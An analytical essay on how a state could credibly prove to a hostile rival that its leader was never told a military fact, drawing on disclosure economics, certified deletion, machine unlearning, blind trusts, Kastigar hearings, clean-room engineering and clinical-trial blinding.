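The announcement would still help the rival if leaders believed it early enough. A leader who expected the rival to threaten regardless would do better to know the count and concede, and so would never give the order. The rival would then collect its 4 without a fight.

The difficulty comes once a leader has given the order and can no longer look. The rival now loses 6 by sticking to the policy and nothing in this crisis by dropping it. The policy has become the kind of threat that interested Schelling, one that its maker would rather not carry out. A leader who made the ignorance visible and irreversible before the rival bound itself to the policy has little reason to believe the threat.

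The partner in the envelope game also has a policy of leaving anyone who looks. His policy is much easier to believe than the rival's, because leaving protects him, while the rival would have to start a war to keep its word. A player who has looked will cooperate when the temptation is weak and betray the partner when it is strong, so on average the partner loses by dealing with such a player.

Future crises could make that worthwhile. Suppose that a single war would persuade every later leader to read the reports, so that the rival gained 4 in each later crisis instead of 0. The rival would need an average of one and a half further crises to recover its loss of 6, which requires at least a 60% chance that each crisis will lead to another. If it lost 16 in the war, it would need four further crises and a chance of at least 80%. These figures overstate the policy's value, because they count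 a distant gain as fully as an immediate loss and assume that one war would persuade every later leader. The policy might still attract a strong state with disputes along several borders, but a state that risked nuclear war over its only disputed island could not expect to profit from its reputation afterwards.

The rival loses much less by keeping to the policy if it doubts that the leader is ignorant. If it puts the chance of ignorance at 50%, it loses only 1 on average by sending the ultimatum, and a single later concession would more than make up for that. If it is certain the leader is ignorant, it loses the full 6. So although good proof exposes the leader's intent, it also increases the rival's loss from punishing that intent.

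Anger could sustain the policy even when calculation would not. Five of the twelve Cologne responders who faced chosen ignorance refused the unfavourable offer, although they were playing once and anonymously, so had no reputation to protect. But they gave up only €1 each, and few governments would go to war over an island they did not think worth fighting for just because its owner had been devious. Public opinion might push a government further than its own judgement would.

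A milder punishment would be more believable than war. Visible ignorance is worth 3 to the leader, so trade sanctions that lowered the leader's payoff by more than 3 would make the order a bad idea, provided the leader expected them. If the sanctions lowered the rival's own payoff by only 1 or 2, it could recover the loss from one later concession. The rival might also avoid having to punish the leader by making the leader better informed. If it published a convincing photograph of the empty depot before committing itself to the ultimatum, the leader's staff would have to withhold newspapers as well as stock reports to keep the leader ignorant.

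## Why not knowing is harder to prove than knowing

A leader who wanted to prove that they knew the missile count could simply state it. The rival's spies have the number, so a correct answer would be proof unless it was a lucky guess. A leader who doesn't know the count can only repeat the war plans' assumption of "about a month's supply", but a leader who has read the reports could give the same answer. Similarly, a high exam score shows that a student knows the subject, but a student who knows it could still get a low score on purpose.

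### Hiding among the uninformed

Accounting researchers encountered this problem in the 1980s, when they asked why managers withhold news that would cost nothing to publish. If everybody knows that a manager has news, and any announcement must be true, staying silent should not help the manager. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching notes by Smith, illustrates this with students whose grade averages range evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students with at least 3.8 reveal their grades, an employer will assume that a silent student has about 2.9. Every silent student above 2.9 then does better to reveal their grades, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 2.45, and so on down to the bottom of the class.

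Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that this logic can fail because a manager sometimes has no news and cannot credibly say so. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, showed that managers then disclose only part of what they know, because investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is uninformed or has bad news.

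Smith solves a version with three possible values. As an invented example, suppose a company is worth 80, 100 or 120, with chances of a quarter, a half and a quarter, and its manager knows the value 80% of the time. Managers who know that it is 100 or 120 announce it, while those who know that it is 80 keep quiet. Then 20% of all managers are silent because of bad news and another 20% because they know nothing, so investors value a silent company at 90. The managers with bad news gain 10, while the uninformed ones, whose companies are worth 100 on average, lose 10 and can do nothing about it. If managers knew the value 95% of the time, the price of a silent company would fall to about 83, because the rarer real ignorance is, the more likely it is that a silent manager is hiding bad news.

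The leader on the island is in a worse position than the uninformed manager. Managers with good or average news disclose it, which raises the chance that a silent manager is uninformed from 20% to 50%. But the rival already knows that the depots are low, and every leader wants to pass as ignorant, so they all claim to be. If 20% of leaders are ignorant, only 20% of those claims are true, which is half of what the leader needs to deter the rival.

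*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats this model as a case of a broader one, in which the sender has a private cost of disclosing that the receiver can only estimate. An outsider can hardly tell a manager who has nothing to say from one who would lose by speaking.

Events can expose someone who was only pretending not to know. Jung and Kwon suggest that if investors learn of bad news from another source, and the manager then reveals that things are not as bad as they feared, the manager must have been withholding information. The rival could set a similar trap by announcing that the garrison had missiles for only three hours. If the leader replied that it had enough for a day, the rival would learn that the leader had known. But if the leader said nothing, the rival would learn little, because a disciplined liar would also stay silent.

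The chance to pass as uninformed also encourages people to learn. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, modelled firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. Firms investigate more if they are allowed to keep quiet about bad results, because consumers cannot tell a firm that found a danger from one that never looked. If the law makes firms publish whatever they find, they investigate less, and consumers can take silence to mean real ignorance.

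A state could copy this by requiring its leader to publish any stock figure they had seen. But Polinsky and Shavell assume that the authorities can at least sometimes discover whether a firm has the information. A law for leaders would need someone who could discover the same about a leader, which is the original problem.

### Closing the channels

Nothing the leader says can settle whether the leader knows the count, so the evidence has to concern how the leader could have found out. It has to show that every route by which the count could have reached the leader was closed between two stated dates. There are at least eight such routes.

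| Channel | How the count could reach the leader | What the rival would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Reports and briefings | It appears in the daily folder, perhaps in an annex | Everything that went into the folder |
| Conversation | An officer, minister or relative mentions it | Everyone the leader met or telephoned, and what they said |
| The advisor | It releases the count, or answers a question in a way that gives it away | All its exchanges with the leader |
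| Direct sight | The leader visits a depot or sees a photograph | The leader's movements and screens |
| Outside sources | A newspaper, an ally or the rival reveals it | What the leader read, watched and received |
| Related figures | The leader works it out from budgets, supply flights or requests for help | Every figure that would allow the calculation |
| Prearranged signals | A harmless phrase means "stocks are low" | Any agreement made before the monitoring began |
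| Earlier knowledge | The leader learned it before the first date | A first date earlier than the shortage |

A single open route makes the claim false, so the rival's doubts about each route accumulate. If the rival treats the eight routes as independent and is 95% sure that each was closed, it should be only 66% sure that all of them were. To be 40% sure that all eight were closed, it must be a little over 89% sure of each.

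Folders and depots are the easiest to check, because an inspector knows what to look for. Related figures are harder, since a leader who approves six emergency supply flights to the island can largely infer the missile count. Prearranged signals may be impossible to rule out by monitoring alone. If an aide and the leader agreed a year ago that a question about the leader's mother would convey the count, the aide can pass it on by asking that question, and an inspector reading a complete transcript would see nothing wrong.

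It is easier to prove that a leader doesn't know a recent fact than an old one, because the evidence only has to cover the time since the fact arose. Nobody can account for everything a head of government has heard in a lifetime. But if the depots were full in January and low by June, the leader cannot have learned of the shortage before January, so evidence covering the months since then is enough. A long-standing fact, such as a flaw in the design of the missiles, offers no such starting point unless engineers discovered it only recently.

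### Forgetting and erasure

A leader who was never told a number and one who heard it and forgot it may be equally ignorant, but only the first has any hope of proving that ignorance. A forgotten number may come back when somebody mentions something related, and the leader may have written it down. People cannot delete a memory on request, but a machine's memory is in known places, so its owner can overwrite it in front of a witness.

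*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compares seven ways for a small device to prove that it has wiped its memory. In the oldest, from 2010, a verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's whole memory, and the device must return a checksum that it can calculate only after receiving the last few bits. To pass, it has to store all the random data, which leaves no room for what was there before.

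The proof fails if the device can get outside help, because a helper could store the data and calculate the answer. All such protocols before 2019 therefore assumed that the device was cut off from everyone but the verifier. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) drops this assumption. The verifier times the replies, and a device that passes the questions to a distant helper answers too late.

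One of these protocols provably erases only a thirty-second of the memory. With 71 timed exchanges, the newer protocols can show that a device has erased 90% of an 8-kilobyte memory, with at most one chance in a thousand that it cheated. The missile count takes up only two bytes, so it could still be stored in the remaining 800 or so. The devices that Gil-Pons and colleagues tested each had less than half a megabyte of memory, far less than any AI advisor would need. No protocol of this kind can show that nobody copied the contents before they were erased.

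Broadbent and Islam's *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (2019) also starts from the problem of copying. Someone who returns a locked safe unopened has given up the papers inside, but someone who returns an encrypted file may have kept a copy, which they can read once they get the key. Broadbent and Islam therefore encrypt the message into a quantum state, which nobody can copy perfectly. The recipient can delete the message by measuring that state in a particular way, which produces ordinary data that proves the deletion. After that, the recipient can't recover the message even with the key. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (2023) demonstrated the protocol in a laboratory with photons, and *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) gave a general way to add certified deletion to existing kinds of encryption.

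Kalai and Raizes (2026), in *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion*, removed one practical obstacle with a scheme in which only the party storing the message needs quantum equipment and anybody can check the certificate. They assume that even quantum computers cannot efficiently solve a mathematical problem called learning with errors. The scheme also allows a "proof of no intrusion", in which the storing party shows, without destroying the message, that no outsider could read it even with the key. This is close to the proof the leader needs, that nobody has accessed the contents, but it covers only a single encrypted copy.

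A deletion certificate also shows only that the holder cannot decrypt the message from now on, not that they never read it. *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) points out that anyone who has the key before the deletion can read the message and remember it. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) argues that a scheme cannot catch such a reader by refusing them a certificate. Successful decryption hardly disturbs the quantum state, so they can read first and delete afterwards. A government would still have to go through the list of channels to show that the leader never had the key.

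Deshpande and Kalai (2018), in *Proofs of Ignorance and Applications to 2-Message Witness Hiding*, show that a person can prove a lack of knowledge for certain mathematical puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The prover makes up a puzzle and proves that she does not know its solution. This is surprising because people who make up puzzles can usually start from the solution and work backwards.

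The method needs puzzles that are hard on average and "random self-reducible", meaning roughly that anyone who could solve randomly chosen examples could solve them all. If both sides trust a shared string of data, the proof needs only one message. The missile count meets none of these conditions. The leader did not make it up, finding it takes no calculation, and dozens of people at the depots could tell the leader the number.

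An AI advisor trained on the stock reports raises another difficulty, because the count is no longer in one place. Deleting the reports from the training data does not remove what the model has already learned from them, as *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) notes. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows that different sets of data can produce the same model, so nobody can prove from the model alone that a particular report was not used to train it. It concludes that developers can only give auditors evidence that they ran a particular procedure.

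*Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes a cryptographic proof that the developer ran the unlearning procedure correctly and that the deleted item is absent from the new training data. A second report giving the same information in other words would be a different item, so the proof would not rule it out. Even when outsiders can examine every number in a model, the proof has to be about the procedure that produced it.

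Erasure may be more useful if the worry is that the leader will telephone the advisor for the missile count on the night of the ultimatum. If the advisor has provably deleted the count, the leader cannot get it from the advisor, but the quartermaster on the island will still know how many missiles are left.

### How strong the evidence must be

No practical test of all these channels would be perfect. A test's strength depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the leader is ignorant than if the leader is informed. In the crisis game, the rival holds back once it puts the chance of ignorance above 40%. If it starts at 10%, the odds of ignorance are 1 to 9 and must rise above 2 to 3. Since 2/3 is six times 1/9, the likelihood ratio must be greater than 6.

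An inspectorate might issue a certificate to 90% of ignorant leaders and, by mistake, to 15% of informed ones. If 100 of 1,000 leaders are ignorant, 90 of them get the certificate, as do 135 of the 900 informed leaders. Of the 225 certified leaders, 90 are therefore ignorant, or 40%. At that probability the rival is indifferent, and any improvement in the test would deter it.

The best way to improve the test is to fail more informed leaders. Certifying every ignorant leader would raise the ratio only from 6 to 6.7, while cutting the share of informed leaders wrongly certified from 15% to 5% would raise it to 18. A more suspicious rival, who starts with a 1% estimate that the leader is ignorant, would require a ratio of 66, so the inspectorate could wrongly certify no more than about one informed leader in 73. Failing the test also hurts an ignorant leader, because a rival who started at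 10% would lower that estimate to 1.3%.

### When the leader can respond to the test

These calculations treat the 10% as fixed, but leaders choose whether to look, and the test changes that choice. Suppose the leader decides whether to learn the count, the inspectorate then issues or refuses its certificate with the same error rates, and the rival sees only the result. With the payoffs of the crisis game, there are three equilibria.

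| Chance that the leader stays ignorant | Chance of a threat with a certificate | Chance of a threat without one | Leader's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | −3 |
| 10% | 37.5% | 100% | about −2.6 |
| 85% | 0 | about 36% | about −0.21 |

In the worst equilibrium for the leader, every leader looks. The inspectorate still issues certificates to 15% of leaders, but the rival knows they are all mistakes and ignores them, so the outcome is the same as without a test.

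In the best equilibrium, the rival never threatens a certified leader and threatens an uncertified one with probability t. An ignorant leader fails to get the certificate 10% of the time and loses 6 if threatened, for an average of −0.6t. An informed leader gets 1 if left alone and 4 less if threatened, and lacks the certificate 85% of the time, for an average of 1 − 3.4t. These averages are equal, at about −0.21, when t is 1/2.8, or about 0.36.

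The rival will threaten some uncertified leaders and spare others only if 40% of all uncertified leaders are ignorant. If q is the chance that the leader stays ignorant, 0.1q must therefore be two thirds of 0.85(1 − q), so q is 0.85. Certified leaders are then ignorant 97% of the time, so the rival is right to leave them alone.

Total obedience is not an equilibrium. If the rival were certain that every leader obeyed, it would attribute any missing certificate to a mistake and never make a threat, so a leader could look safely and gain 1. Some cheating must remain for a missing certificate to be evidence that the leader looked. War therefore occurs about 3% of the time, when the rival threatens an ignorant leader whom the inspectorate failed to certify. Even so, the imperfect certificate recovers nearly all of the 3 points that perfectly visible ignorance is worth.

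The intermediate equilibrium is a tipping point. When exactly 10% of leaders stay ignorant, the rival is indifferent about threatening certified leaders, and if it threatens them 37.5% of the time, leaders are indifferent about looking. If slightly more leaders stayed ignorant, the rival would stop threatening certified leaders, which would make ignorance better than looking and lead more leaders to choose it. If slightly fewer did, the rival would threaten everyone, and the remaining ignorant leaders would start to look. An accurate new inspectorate could therefore still fail because the rival remembered how leaders used to behave.

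To be useful, the test must also pass most of the leaders who stay ignorant, which the likelihood ratio does not measure. A stricter inspectorate might certify 30% of ignorant leaders and 5% of informed ones. The ratio is still 6, but an ignorant leader now misses the certificate 70% of the time. If the rival threatened every uncertified leader and no certified one, a leader would get −4.2 on average by staying ignorant and −2.8 by looking. Threatening uncertified leaders less often would not make ignorance the better choice, and the only equilibrium left is the one in which everybody looks.

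### Commitment under slight noise

The worst equilibrium is an instance of a general result. In some games, one player gains by moving first and letting the other see the move. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that this advantage disappears if the other player's view of the move is even slightly unreliable. The reasoning applies to pure strategies, in which each player does one thing for certain. A rival that is already sure what the leader has done will dismiss any contrary evidence as an error, so the leader has no reason to do what the evidence was supposed to show.

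On the island, the equilibrium in which everyone looks therefore survives any test that makes mistakes, however few. Even if a certificate were right 99% of the time, whether or not the leader had looked, a rival convinced that all leaders look would dismiss it, and the leader would still get −3.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. They showed that his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the result under perfect observation when the noise is small, and that one theory of how players settle on an equilibrium selects it. The best equilibrium of the certificate game is of this type. With the 99% certificate, the leader stays ignorant about 98.5% of the time and gets about −0.015, almost the 0 that comes with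 perfect visibility. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, had found something similar for larger groups: except in special cases, small noise leaves at least one of the original outcomes nearly intact.

Evidence that is costly to examine can cause the same trouble as evidence that contains errors. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the first player's move leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if nobody could observe it, because a player who is already sure of the move has no reason to incur the cost. A cost of checking need not have this effect in the crisis game. If the rival could find out whether the leader knew for a cost of 0.2, there would be a mixed equilibrium in which it checked a quarter of the time, threatened only when it found that the leader knew,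 and faced an ignorant leader 95% of the time. But the equilibrium in which every leader is informed would survive here too, with the rival threatening without checking.

Theory does not determine whether players will reach the good equilibrium or the bad one, so Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with 142 participants in Berlin. Their game has the same structure as the leader's choice. The first mover earned 4.80 marks by committing to a move if the second mover gave way, and 3.20 if the first mover did not commit and the second did not give way. The first mover earned the most, 6.40, by not committing when the second mover gave way anyway. The second mover saw a signal of the first mover's choice, and a numbered chip drawn from an urn determined whether the signal was true.

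When the signal was wrong 1% of the time, the number of first movers who committed rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 of 20 in the fifth. With 10% errors it rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session from 3 of 11 to 9 of 11. Second movers mostly trusted the signal. They saw a signal of commitment 212 times and refused to give way only 16 times. Bagwell's prediction fit the results reasonably well in the first round with 10% errors, but badly once people had some practice.

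States would get far less practice than the students, and each mistake could start a war. Also, the urn's error rate stayed at 1% or 10% whatever the players did, whereas an informed leader would work hard to be among the 15% whom the inspectorate certifies by mistake. The more the rival relied on the certificate, the more the leader would gain from getting one.

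## Institutions that certify that someone was not told

American officials, prosecutors, software companies and medical researchers sometimes have to show that someone never learned a particular fact. Each group has a working procedure for this, with its own weak points.

### Blind trusts

An official who owns shares may be tempted to favour the companies that issued them. US law has provided one remedy, the qualified blind trust, since the Ethics in Government Act of 1978. The official hands the assets to a trustee, who can sell them and buy others without telling the official which. *Executive Branch Qualified Trusts* (Office of Government Ethics, 2012) describes the purpose as reducing conflicts of interest by generally preventing officials from knowing what they own.

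In the executive branch, only the Office of Government Ethics can certify a blind trust, and officials must consult it before they start setting one up. The office must approve the trustee, which has to be an institution and cannot have served as the official's investment adviser. Officials, their families and their representatives may not tell the trustee which investments they would prefer. They may write to the trustee only about non-substantive matters, and the office must approve the letter first. They receive a quarterly report of the trust's total value, but are not told what it holds. Under the office's 2003 rules, the trustee also had to certify each year that it had complied, and keep its books open to inspection. The Senate Ethics Committee's *Qualified Blind Trusts Guide* counts a senator's staff among the "interested parties", which helps to prevent information from reaching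 the senator through the people they talk to every day.

An official knows what went into the trust at the start, so the 2003 rules treated a trust as blind only for assets that no interested party knew about. The original shares still counted as the official's own under the conflict-of-interest laws until the trustee reported that it had sold them or that they were worth less than $1,000. *The Use of Blind Trusts By Federal Officials*, by the Congressional Research Service, notes that the trust becomes blind only as the trustee replaces the old assets with new ones.

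The leader on the island also starts with some old knowledge, having known a year ago that the depots were full. But a notice like the trustee's would not work there, because telling the leader "the stock figure you remember is out of date" would reveal most of what the order was meant to hide. The trustee can say "I have sold your oil shares" without revealing what he or she bought instead.

The quarterly total can reveal information too. Suppose a trust began with $1 million in a single company, whose share price then halved. A total of about $500,000 would suggest that the trustee had kept the shares, while a total of $1 million would suggest that it had sold them before the price fell. An official with fifty holdings would learn much less from the total.

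The Act forbids trustees to disclose the holdings and officials to ask about them, but nobody monitors officials' private conversations, and the trustee who certifies compliance may be the one who leaked. A wilful breach carries a civil fine, which the statute set at up to $10,000. That might deter a senator from asking about an oil company, but hardly a leader who could save a garrison with one telephone call.

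The best-known test of a blind trust involved Bill Frist, then the Senate majority leader. In January 2003 he said in a television interview that, as far as he knew, he owned no shares in HCA, the hospital company his father and brother had helped to found. About two weeks earlier, a trustee had written to tell him that HCA shares had gone into one of his trusts. The letter became public in 2005, after Frist had told his trustees to sell the family's HCA shares and the price had fallen soon afterwards. Federal investigators closed the matter in 2007 without bringing charges. The trustee's letter contradicted Frist's claim of ignorance, but reporters and investigators looked for it only because the timing of the sale seemed suspicious.

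### Evidence free of compelled testimony

The US Constitution protects people from being forced to incriminate themselves, but the government can compel testimony by promising not to use it against the witness. If it later prosecutes the witness, it must prove that all its evidence came from sources independent of the testimony. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), and judges examine the proof at a Kastigar hearing. The prosecutor, much like the leader, must show that information available to many people did not reach them.

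The hardest test of the rule was the prosecution of Oliver North, a White House aide who had helped sell arms secretly to Iran and supply rebels in Nicaragua. In July 1987 Congress compelled him to testify, and he spoke for six days on live national television.

The prosecutor, Independent Counsel Lawrence Walsh, had anticipated the problem. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Political Oversight and the Rule of Law* describes how his staff recorded, or "canned", what witnesses had said before the broadcasts and shielded themselves from North's testimony. They filed material under seal with the court and noted when the testimony reached them anyway. The trial judge spent ten days choosing jurors and excused everyone who remembered anything North had told Congress. In May 1989 the jury convicted North on three counts.

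The following year, in *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the D.C. Circuit set the convictions aside by two votes to one. The majority accepted that the prosecutors had shielded themselves from North's testimony to Congress, but objected that many of the witnesses were "thoroughly soaked" in it. A senior Justice Department official had watched it on his office television to prepare the Attorney General, who later appeared before the grand jury seven times. A CIA lawyer had videotaped most of it, annotated the transcripts and helped colleagues prepare to testify. Robert McFarlane, a former national security adviser and a key witness at the trial, had testified to Congress before North did. After hearing North, he asked to testify again and changed his account.

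The trial judge had told witnesses to stick to what they personally knew. The majority doubted that anyone could do this reliably, since hearing North's testimony might have revived a memory or changed the emphasis of an answer without the witness noticing. They ordered a new hearing to examine the evidence witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. For every item, the prosecutors had to show only that it was more likely than not free of the testimony's influence. They could do this by proving that the witness had never encountered the testimony, or that the witness's evidence was on record beforehand. In a second opinion that November, the D.C. Circuit added that other kinds of proof might also suffice, but that shielding the prosecutors from the testimony did not show that the witnesses were unaffected by it.

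The case ended soon after the new hearing began. According to the Office of Independent Counsel's *United States v. Oliver L. North*, McFarlane testified that what he had heard from North had "colored" his evidence at the trial. Walsh agreed to drop the remaining charges in September 1991.

Walsh's precautions had protected too few people. A government could make the same mistake by inspecting every folder that reaches its leader's desk but ignoring the defence minister, who has read the missile count. If the minister argues for withdrawal at every meeting, the leader can guess roughly what the count shows without being told a number.

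Walsh's prosecution of North's former superior, John Poindexter, exposed a different weakness. North, who was a witness, maintained that he could no longer separate his own memories from what he had heard Poindexter tell Congress. For example, he had seen Poindexter destroy a document, but claimed to have learned only from the testimony that it was a presidential authorisation. The trial judge thought North was lying to help a friend, and let him testify. The appeals court also reversed Poindexter's convictions, reasoning that disbelieving a witness who claims to be tainted does not establish that he is untainted. The Office of Independent Counsel complained that a witness who sympathised with the defendant could now disqualify himself just by studying the defendant's testimony.

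On the island, the equivalent witness could be a resentful aide who claims to have told the leader the count over dinner. The leader would have no good way to disprove this, and the rival might well believe the aide because it hopes the leader is informed.

Prosecutors sometimes succeed in proving that a witness was not exposed to protected information. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States of America v. William J. Kilroy* (1994), the indictment rested entirely on one witness, and the trial judge found that he had never had access to the protected information, so he could not have passed any on. The D.C. Circuit (2011) later considered a manslaughter case against security guards whose compelled statements had reached other witnesses. The trial judge found taint in much of the evidence, including a colleague's written journal, and dismissed the case. The appeals court revived it because he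 had thrown out whole accounts where only parts might be tainted. The untainted parts can be identified if someone recorded a witness's account before the witness encountered the compelled statements. It is much harder to prove that a leader who talks to hundreds of people a month has not been told something than to prove it of a single witness who never saw the material.

### Clean rooms

Copyright law forbids copying a program but not writing a similar one independently. A company imitating a competitor's product may therefore need to show that its programmers never saw the original code. In a "clean room", one team studies the original and describes what it does. A second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from the description alone. A lawyer or manager checks what passes between the teams, and the company records it.

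In the early 1980s, Phoenix Technologies used two groups to imitate IBM's BIOS, the built-in program that starts a personal computer. One group read IBM's published code and wrote a specification, and programmers who had not read the code wrote the replacement. IBM did not challenge the result in court, so no judge examined Phoenix's records.

A leak in a clean room can show up in the product. If the new program repeats the original's mistakes, or a pointless quirk that the description had no reason to mention, one of the programmers who weren't supposed to see the original code probably has. A leader can similarly reveal that he has been told, by quietly asking an ally for air-defence missiles that the war plans suggest he does not need.

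A federal judge in California considered clean-room evidence in *NEC v. Intel*, decided in 1989. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor. NEC could not plead ignorance, because its programmer had studied Intel's code. During the dispute, it therefore had someone who had not seen that code write microcode for the same hardware in a clean room. The result also resembled Intel's. The judge took this as compelling evidence that hardware constraints explained the similarities, and ruled that NEC had not infringed.

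NEC won by showing what an ignorant person would have produced, which was enough because the court was judging finished work. A government could similarly give a stand-in the leader's folders, without the missile count, and ask how the stand-in would answer an ultimatum. A refusal would support the claim that an ignorant leader would refuse. But the rival already believes that claim and doubts that this leader is ignorant.

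### Asking patients to guess

Patients in a blinded clinical trial do not know whether they are getting the real treatment or a dummy, and often neither do the doctors or the people who assess the results. If they knew, their hopes and expectations might affect what patients report and how staff treat them. The researchers usually vouch for the blinding themselves. Under *CONSORT 2025*, a reporting standard for trials, they should explain how they achieved it, including any flavouring used to disguise a drug's taste (*explanation and elaboration*, 2025).

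Blinding is the only one of the four procedures with a routine numerical test of the person who is supposed not to know. Researchers ask participants to guess which treatment they had. Bang's blinding index, introduced in 2004, is the number of correct guesses in one group minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of people in the group, including those who answered "don't know". It runs from −1, when everyone guesses wrong, to 1, when everyone guesses right. Zero means right and wrong guesses balance, as they would if people were guessing at random.

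*Evaluating blinding in trials of endometrial scratching* (Lensen, Afroz and colleagues, 2026) applied the index to a procedure intended to help women conceive. Doctors either took a small sample from the lining of the womb or only pretended to. Of the 139 women who had the real procedure, 89 guessed correctly which one they had received, 18 guessed wrong and 32 did not know, so the index was (89 − 18)/139, or 0.51. In the sham group, 72 of 139 guessed correctly and 40 guessed wrong, so it was (72 − 40)/139, or 0.23. According to *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025), researchers commonly accept blinding if the index lies within 0.2 of zero, or within 0.3 on a looser standard. The real-procedure group failed both standards, and the sham group failed only the stricter one.

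The doctors knew which procedure they were performing, so to avoid revealing it they gave every woman the same instructions, took about the same time over each procedure and asked every patient to cough at the same point. But the real procedure hurt more, with an average pain score of 4.5 out of 10 compared with 1.4, and it caused bleeding the next day in 67% of women compared with 16%. No gatekeeper could have prevented these effects of the treatment from giving patients clues about which procedure they had received.

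A correct guess is not always knowledge, though. Some women guessed at the end of the study, when they knew whether they were pregnant. All nine pregnant women in the real-procedure group guessed that they had had the real procedure, and so did five of the eight in the sham group. These women seem to have taken their pregnancy as evidence of the real procedure. Most were right, but probably by luck, since the trials found no sign that the procedure affected the chance of pregnancy. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues discuss, all 42 patients who had real acupuncture guessed correctly, giving an index of 1, but 19 of the 21 who had the sham also thought it was real. The guess "real" was thus only about 1.1 times as likely from someone who had received the real treatment, which made it almost useless for identifying who had.

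Few researchers run such tests. *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain* describes an early survey by Hróbjartsson, which found that only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials, or 2%, reported one. Tests are more common in trials of psychedelic drugs, where blinding is unusually difficult. *Control conditions in randomized trials of psychedelics* (Nayak, Bradley and Kleykamp, 2023) found them in 14 of 81 blinded trials, with generally poor results. A more recent review by Diana Orsini, Josh Rosenblat and colleagues found them in 33 of 112. *Psychedelics 'promising but not prime time,' say researchers* (Giroday, 2026) reports the review's finding that blinding failed for more than 90% of participants in trials of psilocybin, LSD and ayahuasca, and for up to 85% in trials of MDMA. These figures show that blinding can fail badly, but they don't represent medicine as a whole, because they come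 from the minority of trials that checked and from drugs that are hard to mistake for a dummy pill. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration rejected MDMA as a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, partly, according to Orsini, because of concerns about blinding.

Patients have little reason to hide what they suspect, but a leader asked for the missile count could guess wrong on purpose. In a large group, this would produce an index near −1, because people who always avoid the right answer must have some idea what it is. A single leader gives only one answer, which is too few to reveal this pattern. Asking might even do harm, since Lensen and colleagues warn that repeated questioning may encourage participants to find out which treatment they had.

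### What a hostile state would lack

The four procedures have a good deal in common.

| | The fact withheld | Who controls access to it | Records made at the time | Cost of failure | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind trust | What the trust holds | The trustee | Accounts and approved letters | Fines | The ethics office and the courts |
| Kastigar hearing | The compelled testimony | The prosecutors, for their own staff | Sealed statements and notes of exposure | Loss of the evidence or the case | The courts |
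| Clean room | The original code | A lawyer or manager | A log of what passed between the teams | Damages for copying | The courts |
| Blinded trial | Who got which treatment | The trial staff | The allocation list and the guesses | Rejection of the results | Regulators and other researchers |

A hostile rival could easily agree on the fact, because the number of missiles on the island on a given date is as definite as the contents of a share portfolio.

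The leader's state can also name an advisor as gatekeeper, but the advisor works for the leader. The Office of Government Ethics would not approve a blind-trust trustee who took orders from the official. Prosecutors can shield their own staff from information, but they must then prove in a hearing that they did it properly, and the defendant's lawyers can question them.

The leader's staff can also keep records, but the rival cannot question the people who wrote them and may never see the records themselves. In North's case, the US government refused to declassify some of the material that the judge thought the defence needed, although part of it was already public. The government let the central conspiracy charge against North be dropped rather than reveal the material to an American court. It would presumably be even less willing to show a hostile state a year of the president's briefings.

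The rival cannot fine the leader or disqualify the advisor. The leader's own courts might be able to, but a rival that doubts the leader is unlikely to trust them to punish him for learning how many missiles his own army has.

The lack of a common judge is the most serious gap. Walsh's office thought the appeals court had misread the law and asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling. When the Court declined, Walsh went back for the hearing the appeals court had ordered, then dropped the case. Nothing obliges a rival to accept a ruling in that way. If an arbitrator certified that the leader had not seen the count, a rival that thought the arbitrator naive could still send its ultimatum immediately.

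Even a judge whom both sides accepted might apply the wrong standard. In North's case, the dissenting judge, Patricia Wald, noted that his lawyers could not identify any tainted testimony. She thought the majority's rules would make it virtually impossible to try anyone whom Congress had compelled to testify. The majority accepted that a guilty defendant might go free because they were protecting a constitutional right. A rival that demanded line-by-line proof would, like the stricter inspectorate in the certificate game, fail so many ignorant leaders that none would bother to obey the order.

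## How a state could show a hostile rival that its leader was not told

Hostile states share no judge, so the leader's government would have to let the rival check the claim for itself. No established procedure exists for this, but a government could try to build one from the safeguards used in blind trusts and court hearings and the methods of arms inspectors. The government would define the facts to withhold, restrict them to a named group, monitor the leader's contacts, admit observers the rival trusts, and set an end date.

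### Five steps

The government begins by writing down what the leader will not receive. An order covering only the number of missiles on the island would be easy to check, but it would reveal which number matters. A broader order might cover ammunition, fuel and spare parts at every garrison. Either version must also cover figures from which the stocks could be inferred, such as emergency purchases. A government that wanted to cheat could leave out one of these figures so that the leader could work out the rest. Broader orders also do more harm to the leader's ordinary decisions. For example, a leader who never sees fuel stocks may order an exercise that the garrisons cannot sustain.

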